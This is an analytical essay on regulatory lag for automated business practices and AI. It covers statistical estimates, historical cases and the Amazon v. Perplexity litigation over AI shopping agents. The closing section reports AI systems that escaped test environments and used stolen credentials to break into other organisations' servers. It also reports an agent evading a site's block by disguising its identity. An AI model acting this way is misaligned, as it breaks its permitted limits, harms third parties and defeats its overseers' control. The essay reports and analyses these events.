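Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, argued that AI was moving towards regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995. The OECD issued its AI principles in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

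Those dates give delays of 15 years and two years, which would make the AI response far more than twice as fast. But the 15 years end with an adopted law and the two years with a proposal. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, which makes the AI delay about five years. The paper allows that the OECD may have been late on one subject and early on the other, which may be why it claims only "twice". If the count starts from the first published AI principles the paper mentions, a British set for robotics from 2011, the AI delay is 13 years, nearly the same as the other 15.

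The OECD's date is also a poor starting point for measuring the delay in data protection law, since France already had a statute in 1978. The comparison uses one pair of cases. Most of the paper's writers worked for Playtech, a gambling software company, and they worried that fast legislation would crowd out other ways of holding firms to account.

### Six AI milestones in four jurisdictions

The same 2026 study that compares AI with aviation makes the most direct attempt to measure the lag for AI. Its author, writing on an online forum, chose six milestones in language models, driverless cars and protein prediction. For each one the author looked up three dates in the United States, the EU, Britain and China:

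- the announcement of the capability;
- the first official document that recognised it;
- the first binding rule that covered it.

The total delay is the recognition lag, the time from a capability's release to a government's recognition of it, plus the response lag, the time from recognition to binding law. In observations up to the end of 2025, governments usually recognised a capability quickly and took much longer to write binding law. The EU's recognition lag for ChatGPT was about minus 19 months because the Commission had proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT's release.

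The study gives two sets of medians for the total lag, and they are far apart:

| Jurisdiction | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months | 31 months |
| EU | Between 32.1 and 62.2 months | At least 62 months |
| United States and Britain | None | Not reached |

The second set comes from what the study calls a collapsed analysis. Most likely, this analysis treats the releases of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as one technology with one starting date, while the first set counts them separately. This fits the dates, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 32.1 months after ChatGPT's release and 62.2 months after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. The "lower" and "upper" bounds for the EU therefore seem to come from measuring the delay for a single law from two starting dates.

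China's figures also depend on the start date. The study reports a response to ChatGPT in 8.5 months and to GPT-4 in 5.0, but both counts end on 15 August 2023, when the generative AI measures took effect. China looks faster on GPT-4 only because OpenAI released it later. Counted from the GPT-3 paper, the first relevant Chinese rules, on synthetic media, took 31 months. Treating language models as one technology leaves three to compare: driverless cars at about 9.5 months, language models at 31, and protein prediction, which has no binding rule yet. The median is 31 months.

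The collapsed figures are better because they do not count one law several times, but a median of three technologies is weak evidence. Without protein prediction, China's median would fall from 31 months to 9.5 if the lower of the two remaining values were used, or to about 20 if they were averaged. In the United States, the only short lag was 24 months, for driverless cars, and most other rules were not yet in place when observation stopped.

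One person chose the milestones and coded the dates, and nobody has repeated the work. The study measures delays from an announcement, so they are longer than they would be if measured from commercial use. The results also depend on which law counts as covering a capability. This choice matters little for China's measures, which legislators aimed at chatbots, but considerably for protein prediction, which general laws on dangerous pathogens may partly cover.

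### The Governance Lag Index

The second dataset starts from failures instead of capabilities. Failure-First, a project that tests how AI systems behave under attack, compiles what it calls the Governance Lag Index. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, defines it by four dates: when researchers first documented a failure, when a non-binding framework addressed it, when a legislature enacted a law, and when a regulator could enforce that law. The Index adds up the three gaps:

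$$(T_{\text{framework}} - T_{\text{doc}}) + (T_{\text{enact}} - T_{\text{framework}}) + (T_{\text{enforce}} - T_{\text{enact}}) = T_{\text{enforce}} - T_{\text{doc}}.$$

The total delay depends only on the first and last dates because the middle dates cancel, so a framework that appears years earlier does not shorten it.

In the version with 90 events, only nine have an enforcement date. Their median lag is 2,032 days, or 5.6 years. The shortest, 65 days, runs from a near miss between a Waymo car and a school bus to a recall. The longest, 3,008 days, concerns racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

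The 5.6-year median covers only nine of the 90 events. The other 81 are right-censored, meaning that their lags had not ended when the data were collected, so 5.6 years is not the typical lag for all 90. Suppose that ten failures became public three years ago, and regulators gained power over one of them after two months and over none of the rest. The median of the finished cases would be two months, although the other nine had already waited three years. Statisticians instead use a survival curve, which estimates the share of cases still unfinished after each length of time. The median is the time at which that share falls to one half. With only nine of 90 cases finished, the curve may never fall that far. By the Index's own measure of the lag, 5.6 years is therefore probably too short.

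Those terms make the law look slower than it was, however, because the Index mostly leaves out general law. ProPublica published its findings on COMPAS in May 2016, and in July the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores only with written warnings about their limits. The remedy was weak, but the legal response took two months, compared with eight years in the Index.

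The comparisons with other industries are worse because they don't measure the same thing. Wedd gives four and a half months for aviation, from the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX to the grounding of the fleet, and about four months for nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. In both cases regulators used powers they already had. For AI, Wedd keeps counting until a statute specifically requires protection against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads). By the aviation standard, Italy's restriction of ChatGPT after 120 days would make AI regulation about as fast. Another of the project's tables compares the AI median with the time regulators take to approve new aircraft, reactors and drugs. Approval time is how long a product waits for permission, not how long the law takes to respond to a product already in use.

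Different versions of the Index also contradict one another. The first version had ten events and a later one had 154. A post on a version with 133 entries reports only one fully computable lag, 1,421 days for prompt injection, although the 90-event version had nine and listed prompt injection as unfinished. The 1,421 days appear to end on 2 August 2026, the planned start of the AI Act's high-risk rules before legislators postponed them. That date was still in the future when the post came out. The same post dates the Act's first bans to February 2026, a year after they took effect.

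Wedd describes the Index as a proposal that needs further validation. The project also sells services based on its research, so it benefits when regulation looks inadequate. Academic work has not yet produced the missing measurements. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots that run on general AI models, proposes similar indicators, including the time institutions take to respond, but leaves measurement to future pilot projects.

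### Disasters and public attention

The 2026 milestone study found that regulatory events concerning AI became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, without any AI disaster, although it repeats the common view that governments regulate other industries only after a disaster. The study combined a worldwide database of news articles with Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. These events rose from 0.15 a month before the release to 1.00 a month after it, when news coverage of AI was also at its most positive.

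The statistical evidence is weaker than the chart makes it look. Those rates imply only about 14 events in the eight years before the release and 37 in the three years after, and the list mixes binding rules with other official acts. Public searches predicted favourable coverage (*p* = 0.006), but coverage did not predict searches (*p* = 0.905), so journalists seem to have followed the public. It remained unclear whether attention caused the regulation, because the tests could not separate the effect of attention from a general rise in everything connected with AI.

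The data show that the law can respond without a disaster, and the historical cases confirm this. Credit scoring and fare signalling had no trigger event, and the exposé of rent-setting software followed no accident. Disasters may still speed up the law when they happen. Failure-First's own account of the Waymo recall lists the conditions as an identifiable incident, publicity, and a regulator that already had authority over the product.

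Where regulators lack authority, a disaster speeds up the legal response most if somebody has already drafted a law. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress passed a drug safety act in June 1938. Senators had been working on versions of the bill since 1933. The Market Access Rule and the spoofing ban were also under way before the flash crash.

A proper test would start from a list of accidents and scandals, including those that legislators ignored, and compare what followed with ordinary periods. Neither dataset does this. The AI figures suggest only that heavy public interest can partly substitute for a disaster in prompting official activity. They do not show that this activity leads to binding rules, and by the study's count the United States and Britain had few of those by the end of 2025.

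## The historical cases in one table

Nobody has published dates for these practices under a single set of rules, but the case histories contain enough dates to build a table. Eight rows would be a small sample, so the table includes five more practices.

### Five more practices

Automated telephone calls spread in the late 1980s, when telemarketers began to use machines that dialled numbers and played a recording. Waller, Heidtke and Stewart (2014) report in *The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* that by 1992 more than forty states had restricted these machines or other telemarketing, but that state law could not reach calls from other states. President George H. W. Bush signed the federal act on 20 December 1991, and said in his *Statement on Signing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* that his administration had opposed the bill.

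Bulk email grew out of advertisements copied to thousands of internet discussion groups, a practice two Arizona lawyers made notorious in 1994. The FTC's *Commission Enforcement Actions Involving the Internet and Online Services* (2003) lists a case from 19 March 1996 against a credit repair business that had advertised in about 3,000 groups. Nevada passed a state statute in 1997 (Sorkin, *Spam Legislation in the United States*, 2003), and Congress passed a federal one in December 2003.

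Ticket bots are programs that buy seats as soon as they go on sale so their owners can resell them. Wiseguy Tickets was using them by about 2002, and federal prosecutors charged its operators with fraud and hacking in 2010. Several states banned the bots before Congress did in 2016, and the first case under the federal act came on 14 January 2021, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

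Robo-advisers are programs that choose and adjust a customer's investments. Wealthfront and Betterment both started in 2008, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Robo-Advisors Came to Slay Industry Giants, but Instead Schooled Them* (2021). The SEC (2018) brought its first cases against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018, under a 1940 statute.

Hiring algorithms sort or reject job applicants. On 9 August 2019, Illinois signed a statute on software that analyses video interviews (Starkman, *Illinois Regulates Employers' Use of AI During the Hiring Process*). New York City's better-known law, which requires bias audits, passed in November 2021, but the city postponed enforcement twice, until 5 July 2023 (dates from JD Supra). In May 2022, before enforcement began, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal job discrimination agency, sued a tutoring company over its recruiting software.

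### The table

The numbers are years from adoption, with the year of the event in brackets. A plus sign marks a right-censored case.

| Practice | Adoption | First enforcement | First specific rule | First specific statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 1999 | 11 (2010) | 11 (2010) | 27+ |
| Biased airline screens | 1976 | 8+ | 8 (1984) | 50+ |
| Fare signalling | April 1988 | 4.7 (1992) | 38+ | 38+ |
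| Yield management | January 1985 | 41+ | 41+ | 41+ |
| Credit scoring | 1958 | 22 (1980) | 18 (1976) | 18 (1976) |
| Surge pricing | December 2011 | 2.5 (2014) | 2.4 (2014) | 2.4 (2014) |
| Rent-setting software | 2002 | 21 (2023) | 22 (2024) | 23 (2025) |
| Personalised prices | 2012 | 10 (2022) | 13 (2025) | 13 (2025) |
| Automated calls | About 1987 | Unclear | 4 at most (1991) | 4 at most (1991) |
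| Bulk email | 1994 | 2 (1996) | 3 (1997) | 3 (1997) |
| Ticket bots | 2002 | 8 (2010) | 14 at most (2016) | 14 at most (2016) |
| Robo-advisers | 2008 | 10 (2018) | 18+ | 18+ |
| Hiring algorithms | 1996 | 26 (2022) | 23 (2019) | 23 (2019) |

The table includes only American law, from any level of government. A city ordinance counts as a specific rule but not as a statute, which is why rent-setting software has different dates in the last two columns. Non-binding guidance counts as neither, so the table excludes the SEC staff's advice to robo-advisers of 23 February 2017. *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (Anderson, Burns and colleagues, 2017) describes that advice as a reminder of existing duties.

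The dates for automated calls and ticket bots are marked "at most" because some states legislated before Congress did. The table uses the federal dates because those are firm, so both lags are probably too long. The enforcement column includes biased airline reservation screens only until 1984, when the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules banned them. The table omits ride-hailing as a service because licensing a car company is not a response to a decision made by software.

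### Counting the unfinished cases

Eight of the thirteen practices have a specific statute, and the median lag for those eight is 13.5 years. That figure is too short because it leaves out the five practices that still have no specific statute. Counting the time elapsed so far as the lag for those five raises the median to 18 years, which is also too short because their lags are still growing.

The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It draws on an unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it, and then lets it leave without recording an event. The estimated share of practices still without a statute after *t* years is

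$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where each $t_i$ is a lag at which at least one practice got its statute, $d_i$ is the number that got one at that point, and $n_i$ is the number still under observation without one just before.

The calculation goes through the last column of the table from the shortest lag to the longest:

| Years since adoption | Practice | *n* | *d* | 1 − *d*/*n* | *S*(*t*) |
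|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Surge pricing | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Bulk email | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Automated calls | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.77 |
| 13 | Personalised prices | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.69 |
| 14 | Ticket bots | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.62 |
| 18 | Credit scoring | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.54 |
| 23 | Rent-setting software and hiring algorithms | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.36 |

Until year 14 the calculation is ordinary counting. Five of the thirteen practices have a statute, so 8/13, or 0.62, do not. The method starts to matter after year 18. Robo-advisers have been in use for 18 years without a statute, and nobody can know whether they will get one in year 19 or year 40. They are therefore counted among the eight at year 18 and dropped afterwards, so *n* falls from eight to six although only one practice got a statute.

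The median is therefore 23 years, where *S*(*t*) first drops below one half. The curve then stays at 0.36 because the four remaining practices (high-frequency trading, fare signalling, yield management and biased screens) have no statute.

The same method gives the medians for the other two columns.

| Event | Practices counted | Median of finished cases | Kaplan-Meier median | Shortest and longest |
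|---|---|---|---|---|
| First enforcement | 12 | 10 years | 10 years | 2 to 41+ years |
| First specific rule | 13 | 12 years | 14 years | 2.4 to 41+ years |
| First specific statute | 13 | 13.5 years | 23 years | 2.4 to 50+ years |

The correction is largest for statutes because they have the most unfinished cases. It is very small for enforcement because nearly every practice on the list eventually led to enforcement.

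Kaplan-Meier assumes that a practice that leaves the count early has the same prospects as those that stay. That is doubtful for robo-advisers. The SEC already supervises investment advisers, so Congress has less reason to write a statute for robo-advisers than it had for ticket bots.

### Moving the start date

Several practices have a second plausible adoption date. High-frequency trading could date from 1988, in the early days of Automated Trading Desk, or from 2007, when Regulation NMS was fully in force. Robo-advice could date from 1996, the founding year of Financial Engines, which ThinkAdvisor calls the first robo-type adviser.

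Hiring algorithms are the hardest case to assign a start date. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Databases Give Resumes More Than a Scan* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Resumes of More Job Seekers Must First Get by a Computer* both described résumé-reading computers in early 1996, so the practice began no later than that. The second article said that large corporations were increasingly turning to them. CXR's *1908's*, a recruiting industry timeline, puts the founding of the software firm Resumix in 1988. If the practice is defined as machine-learning analysis of video interviews, the start date is about 2015.

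There are two sets of medians below, one using the earliest of these dates and one using the latest. In the later set, credit scoring also starts in 1989, when the first general-purpose score appeared, and the 2003 act on score disclosure counts as both its first rule and its first statute.

| Kaplan-Meier median | Table's dates | Earlier starts | Later starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First enforcement | 10 years | 21 years | 10 years |
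| First specific rule | 14 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| First specific statute | 23 years | 23 years | 14 years |

Changing the start dates can double the median time to enforcement and cut the median time to a statute by nine years, even though officials acted on the same dates. The three events come in the same order with the table's start dates and with the later ones, but with the earlier ones, the first specific rule comes slightly sooner than the first enforcement.

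The choice of legislature matters as much as the choice of date. If only Congress counts, four of the thirteen practices have a statute: automated calls, bulk email (after nine years), ticket bots and credit scoring. The curve then never falls below 0.67, so it has no median. If Germany's act on high-frequency trading and the EU's code on reservation systems count alongside American law, the median falls from 23 years to 14. That median makes legislators look slightly faster than they are, because the earliest law among several countries will tend to come sooner than the earliest law in any one of them.

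### From the trigger event

Only three of the practices have a legal response that followed a clear trigger event: the flash crash, Hurricane Sandy and ProPublica's article on rent-setting software.

| Months after the trigger event | High-frequency trading | Surge pricing | Rent-setting software | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First enforcement | 4 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| First specific rule | 6 | 19 | 23 | 19 |
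| First specific statute | 199+ | 19 | 36 | 36 |

These medians are about a tenth of those measured from adoption. They are easy to over-interpret, since FINRA's fine for Trillium and the Market Access Rule would probably have come without the flash crash. Automated calls may belong in this table, since Thinkset Magazine, which a consulting firm publishes, credits the 1991 act partly to an incident at Emory, but a single retrospective remark without a date is too little evidence to include them.

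### What thirteen cases cannot show

A common formula for the uncertainty of a Kaplan-Meier estimate, due to the statistician Major Greenwood, puts the standard error at

$$S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{t_i \le t}\frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i-d_i)}}.$$

At 23 years the standard error is 0.36 × √0.149, or about 0.14. The 95% interval for the share of practices still without a statute therefore runs from roughly 9% to 63%.

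That interval covers only chance variation, and the practices were not chosen at random. Writers remember practices that led to a famous law or lawsuit, and the five added practices were easy to add because each led to one. A list of regulated practices will leave out automated decisions such as a mail-order firm's program for choosing who gets a catalogue.

The median time to a statute is sensitive to which practices the list includes. If three more practices that firms have used for over 23 years without a specific statute were added, the estimated share without a statute at 23 years would be 0.49, and the median would still be 23 years. With four, the share would be 0.52 and there would be no median. There are surely more than four such practices, so the statute figure is better read as the median for practices that became controversial than for automated business practices in general.

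The other weak point is how the cases are coded. For example, informed people disagreed about how to classify the EEOC's suit over recruiting software. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) reported a $365,000 settlement of the agency's first AI hiring case. Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI Related Case* more cautiously noted that it was unclear which AI tools, if any, the company had used. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the complaint alleged only that the system asked for dates of birth and automatically rejected women of 55 or over and men of 60 or over.

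That filter counts as enforcement here because software made the decision. If the definition required machine learning, the filter would not count, and the enforcement lag for hiring would change from 26 years to "30 and still running".

Bulk email raises a similar problem. The FTC's 1996 case attacked false promises about credit repair, and would have been just as strong if the firm had advertised on paper. By May 2004 the FTC had brought 62 actions over schemes that used spam, most of them under its general power over deceptive practices. The table includes actions against fraudsters who used bulk email, even when the fraud didn't depend on it. Someone who excluded those actions would probably pick a case under the 2003 act, which the FTC first used in April 2004, and the lag would be ten years instead of two.

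The dates also record when a law arrived, which can be long before it changes anything. According to Sorkin, Delaware made unsolicited bulk email a crime in 1999 but had not tried to enforce the ban by late 2003, when there was more spam than ever. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers' compliance with New York City's hiring law and found published audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies.

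### Testing the theories

The historical cases fit poorly with the stronger version of the pacing problem, in which faster technologies wait longer for a response. Technology has presumably sped up over the period, so under that version later practices should have longer lags. But the median time to a specific rule is 18 years for the seven practices adopted before 1999 and about 13 for the six adopted from 1999 onwards. Calendar years are a crude measure of speed, but the rate at which each practice spread supports the same conclusion. Surge pricing reached dozens of cities within a few years and had a rule after 2.4 years, while credit scoring spread slowly for two decades and got one after 18 years. This may be because fast growth annoys many people at once.

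The cases give somewhat more support to Dickinson's argument that general law is usually enough, but the support is limited. In six cases enforcement came before any specific rule: high-frequency trading, fare signalling, rent-setting software, personalised prices, bulk email and robo-advisers. In four the rule came first: biased screens, credit scoring, surge pricing (by a month) and hiring algorithms. The order is uncertain for automated calls and ticket bots, and yield management has had neither. Enforcement under general law therefore tends to come first, but a median delay of ten years is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law can deal with a practice from the start, unless most of these practices did no harm for most of that time.

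Collingridge's view that late rules will be mild fits the two communications cases well. By 1991 telemarketing calls were generating about $435 billion in sales a year, according to Waller and colleagues. Congress banned recorded calls to homes without consent but let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make exceptions, and in 1992 the FCC exempted a company's calls to anyone who had enquired about its products. California went further with email, banning unsolicited commercial messages in 2003. That December, Congress passed an act that let firms keep emailing people until they objected, and it overrode California's ban before the ban took effect.

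Some rules also predate the practice they affect, as one would expect from Jasanoff's account. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024) amended a 2002 rule, which came six years before Wealthfront and Betterment. The rule lets some internet advisers register with the SEC instead of with the states. It is not in the table because it does not govern the advice, but a start-up that needed only one regulator was surely easier to launch.

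In all three cases, officials acted within about two years of a trigger event. This is weak evidence that they had been waiting for information, because the timing is just as consistent with their not paying attention before then.

### What goes with speed

For a fair comparison, each practice has one date, that of its first enforcement or specific rule, whichever came first. Yield management is the only practice with neither, but its lag is also the longest, so ordinary medians still work.

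| Feature | Median with it | Median without it |
|---|---|---|
| The people harmed knew it at the time | About 3 years (4 practices) | 11 years (9 practices) |
| A regulator already supervised the industry | 10 years (5 practices) | 9 years (8 practices) |
| A clear trigger event | 11 years (3 practices) | 9 years (10 practices) |

Only the first feature, whether victims noticed the practice, makes much difference. They noticed in four cases: automated calls, bulk email, surge pricing and biased screens. The victims who complained about biased screens were rival airlines. The U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. 102-178* records more than 2,300 complaints to the FCC about telemarketing calls in a year. Email produced far more evidence. In the first four months of 2004, consumers forwarded the FTC 490,000 messages that it linked to a single sender, and the FTC had its case almost immediately.

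Ticket bots are a borderline case. Fans knew the tickets were gone but could not see what had bought them. The FTC alleged that the brokers it pursued in 2021 had hidden behind hundreds of fake Ticketmaster accounts. Moving ticket bots into the group whose victims knew of the harm changes the medians to 4 and 14.5 years, so the gap remains.

More surprisingly, the legal response came no sooner in supervised industries such as airlines and finance, even though regulators there had the power to act from the first day. That power seems to help only once officials are paying attention, as it did with biased screens and the Market Access Rule.

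Similarly, a trigger event such as a crash or an exposé shortens the wait for a legal response that follows it but not the wait that precedes it, because such events can come at any time.

Fare signalling is the main exception. It was hidden and caused no scandal, yet it drew a government suit within five years, probably in part because the airlines had left a complete record of their exchanges in a single shared database. Response time may therefore also depend on whether the software leaves records that outsiders can obtain and read, but the table cannot test this because few of the other practices left such records.

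Whoever codes these features already knows how each case turned out, so the comparison is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The fast group has only four practices, so changing one or two judgements about what the victims knew could also shrink the gap considerably.

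## AI agents: the legal record so far

AI agents resemble the older practices that drew a quick response, because the objecting party can often see them at work. Amazon detected one in its online store within about a month of the agent's release and sued three months later. As of 5 December 2026, no public authority appears to have penalised a company for its agent's actions, although agents had by then broken into several other organisations' computers.

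### The adoption date

The best adoption date for AI agents is 23 January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Operator ran a web browser by itself, so a customer could ask it to order groceries or book a table. It handed back control for steps such as entering card details. Because only paying customers could use it, Operator meets the test of regular commercial use better than the free ChatGPT of 2022 did, though OpenAI called both research previews.

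Trading programs and ticket bots were acting on other systems without a person approving each step decades before AI agents. The new capability in 2025 was that a single program could take an instruction in ordinary English and work out the steps on a website nobody had prepared it for.

The lag could also be measured from November 2024, which would add about two months. By then Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, was placing orders on Amazon through a feature called "Buy with Pro". Amazon alleges in its complaint that the orders went through accounts that Perplexity managed itself, according to Retail Insight Network. Measuring from mass use would remove most of the lag, because Meta launched its Muse agent only in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's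 *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Operator was released 681 days, or a little over 22 months, before 5 December 2026. Any legal response to agents that had not occurred by that date therefore has a censored lag of over 22 months.

### Contracts made by machines

American law addressed whether software agents can make contracts 25 years before Operator. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it at the time. Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to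 the person it would bind.

The drafters were thinking of ordering systems that followed fixed instructions. In their official comments, they treated such a program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. They also recognized that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the definition.

These acts made shopping agents easier to sell by removing doubt about whether an order was void because software had placed it. They help less when the agent gets the order wrong. The 1999 Act lets people undo some of their own mistakes when dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. It does not obviously cover a shopper whose own agent orders eleven toasters instead of one.

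### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big lawsuit over AI agents was about whether they could access an online store at all. Amazon (2025) wrote in a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had earlier agreed to keep AI agents out of the Amazon store until the two companies reached terms. In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant could shop for its user. Amazon objected in August that Comet was identifying itself as Google Chrome. According to the legal complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it within 24 hours.

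Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site. Amazon also had a commercial reason to object, since an agent ignores the advertisements it sells. It did not oppose shopping agents in general, however. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon was developing "Buy For Me", which lets people buy from other brands inside its app.

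Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, 285 days after Operator's release. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. Its best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which concerned a company that used Facebook members' passwords, with their consent, to reach their accounts. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw permission even though its members had consented, and that the company broke the 1986 Act by continuing after a warning letter. No court had yet applied this rule to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

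On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win its case against Perplexity because Amazon had not authorised Comet, whatever its customers had allowed. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for the length of the case, which barred Comet's agent from Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the data the agent had collected. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) called the opinion a "shockingly poor effort" because the judge never considered whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant who has been lent a password. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it later that month.

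The appeal judges found the question hard. At the hearing in Seattle in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent.

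### Who enters the site

The answer depended on the route that Comet's messages took. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces the court's clearest description of it to a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others:

1. A shopper who has logged in to Amazon in Comet asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
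3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The browser on the shopper's computer carries them out and sends the request to Amazon.

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction against Perplexity, whose servers never contact Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

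Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney had accepted that Amazon met the loss requirement, but on appeal Amazon failed on the first element. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Access means entering the system, which the shopper's computer did, so the shopper was the one who accessed it.

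According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges reasoned that the court in *Power Ventures* had argued about permission and only assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook. They also relied on the principle that judges should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Comet's visits were a crime, the shoppers who sent it might be criminals too. California's law defines access more broadly, but it too applies to a person who gains or causes access, so that claim failed for the same reason. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product.

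This reasoning moves from the agent being a tool to the shopper being the one who used it, but both the shopper and Perplexity were giving Comet instructions. Amazon made this argument in August when it asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. It said that a user may only type "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then chooses Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through the secure pages. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's conclusion that Perplexity "made all the decisions". The court refused the rehearing on 10 September.

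Amazon's argument is good, but the court avoided it by asking which machine sent the messages. That test is easy to apply, but its result depends on where the developer chooses to run the agent's browser. Operator, for example, ran its browser on OpenAI's computers, so shops received its requests directly from OpenAI. The ruling doesn't settle how the law treats such agents, or agents that act more independently. The judges wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

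In a comment included in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), which appeared on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman discusses a 2007 dispute over ticket bots. Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software, although, as Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves. RMG also helped to disguise where the brokers' requests came from. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an AI company helps its users, and to reach inconsistent results.

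### Back to contract law

The judges also noted that Amazon could still control its site through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If that statement was about the route the messages took, the accusation could undo the ruling, which rests on that one fact.

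LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs is a precedent for a platform losing under the hacking law but winning under a contract. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of data from public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. That November a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon's position is less simple because the people who agreed to its terms are mostly its customers, whom it would not want to sue. The accounts that Perplexity ran in 2024 may give Amazon a more direct claim.

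Amazon began blocking Muse over the same weekend, without waiting for a court ruling. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon accuses Muse of hiding its identity and storing customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

The courts took nine months to answer the Amazon case on appeal, whereas they never answered the main question in *Meyer v. Kalanick*, the price-fixing suit over Uber's fares. Dickinson could fairly cite the Amazon case as evidence that old law copes with new tools, although the answer was that the old law in question did not apply. The dispute was also between two well-funded companies, one of which noticed the practice at once, so it offers little evidence about agents that harm people without their knowledge.

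### Agents that broke in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The system was seeking information it needed to finish a task. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

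On 3 August, the day before the Ninth Circuit ruled, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was sure. The ruling helps a little, because if an agent is a tool, the person using it is the one who gains access. In these incidents, no shopper was using the agent, so the user was the laboratory running the test.

The difficulty is intent, because the 1986 Act covers people who access a computer "intentionally" or, for some offences, "knowingly". No evidence has emerged that any company told its system to enter another network, and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's own intentions would be hard to attribute to the company. The laboratories therefore probably had access without intent, unlike Perplexity, which acted intentionally but, on the court's reading, had no access.

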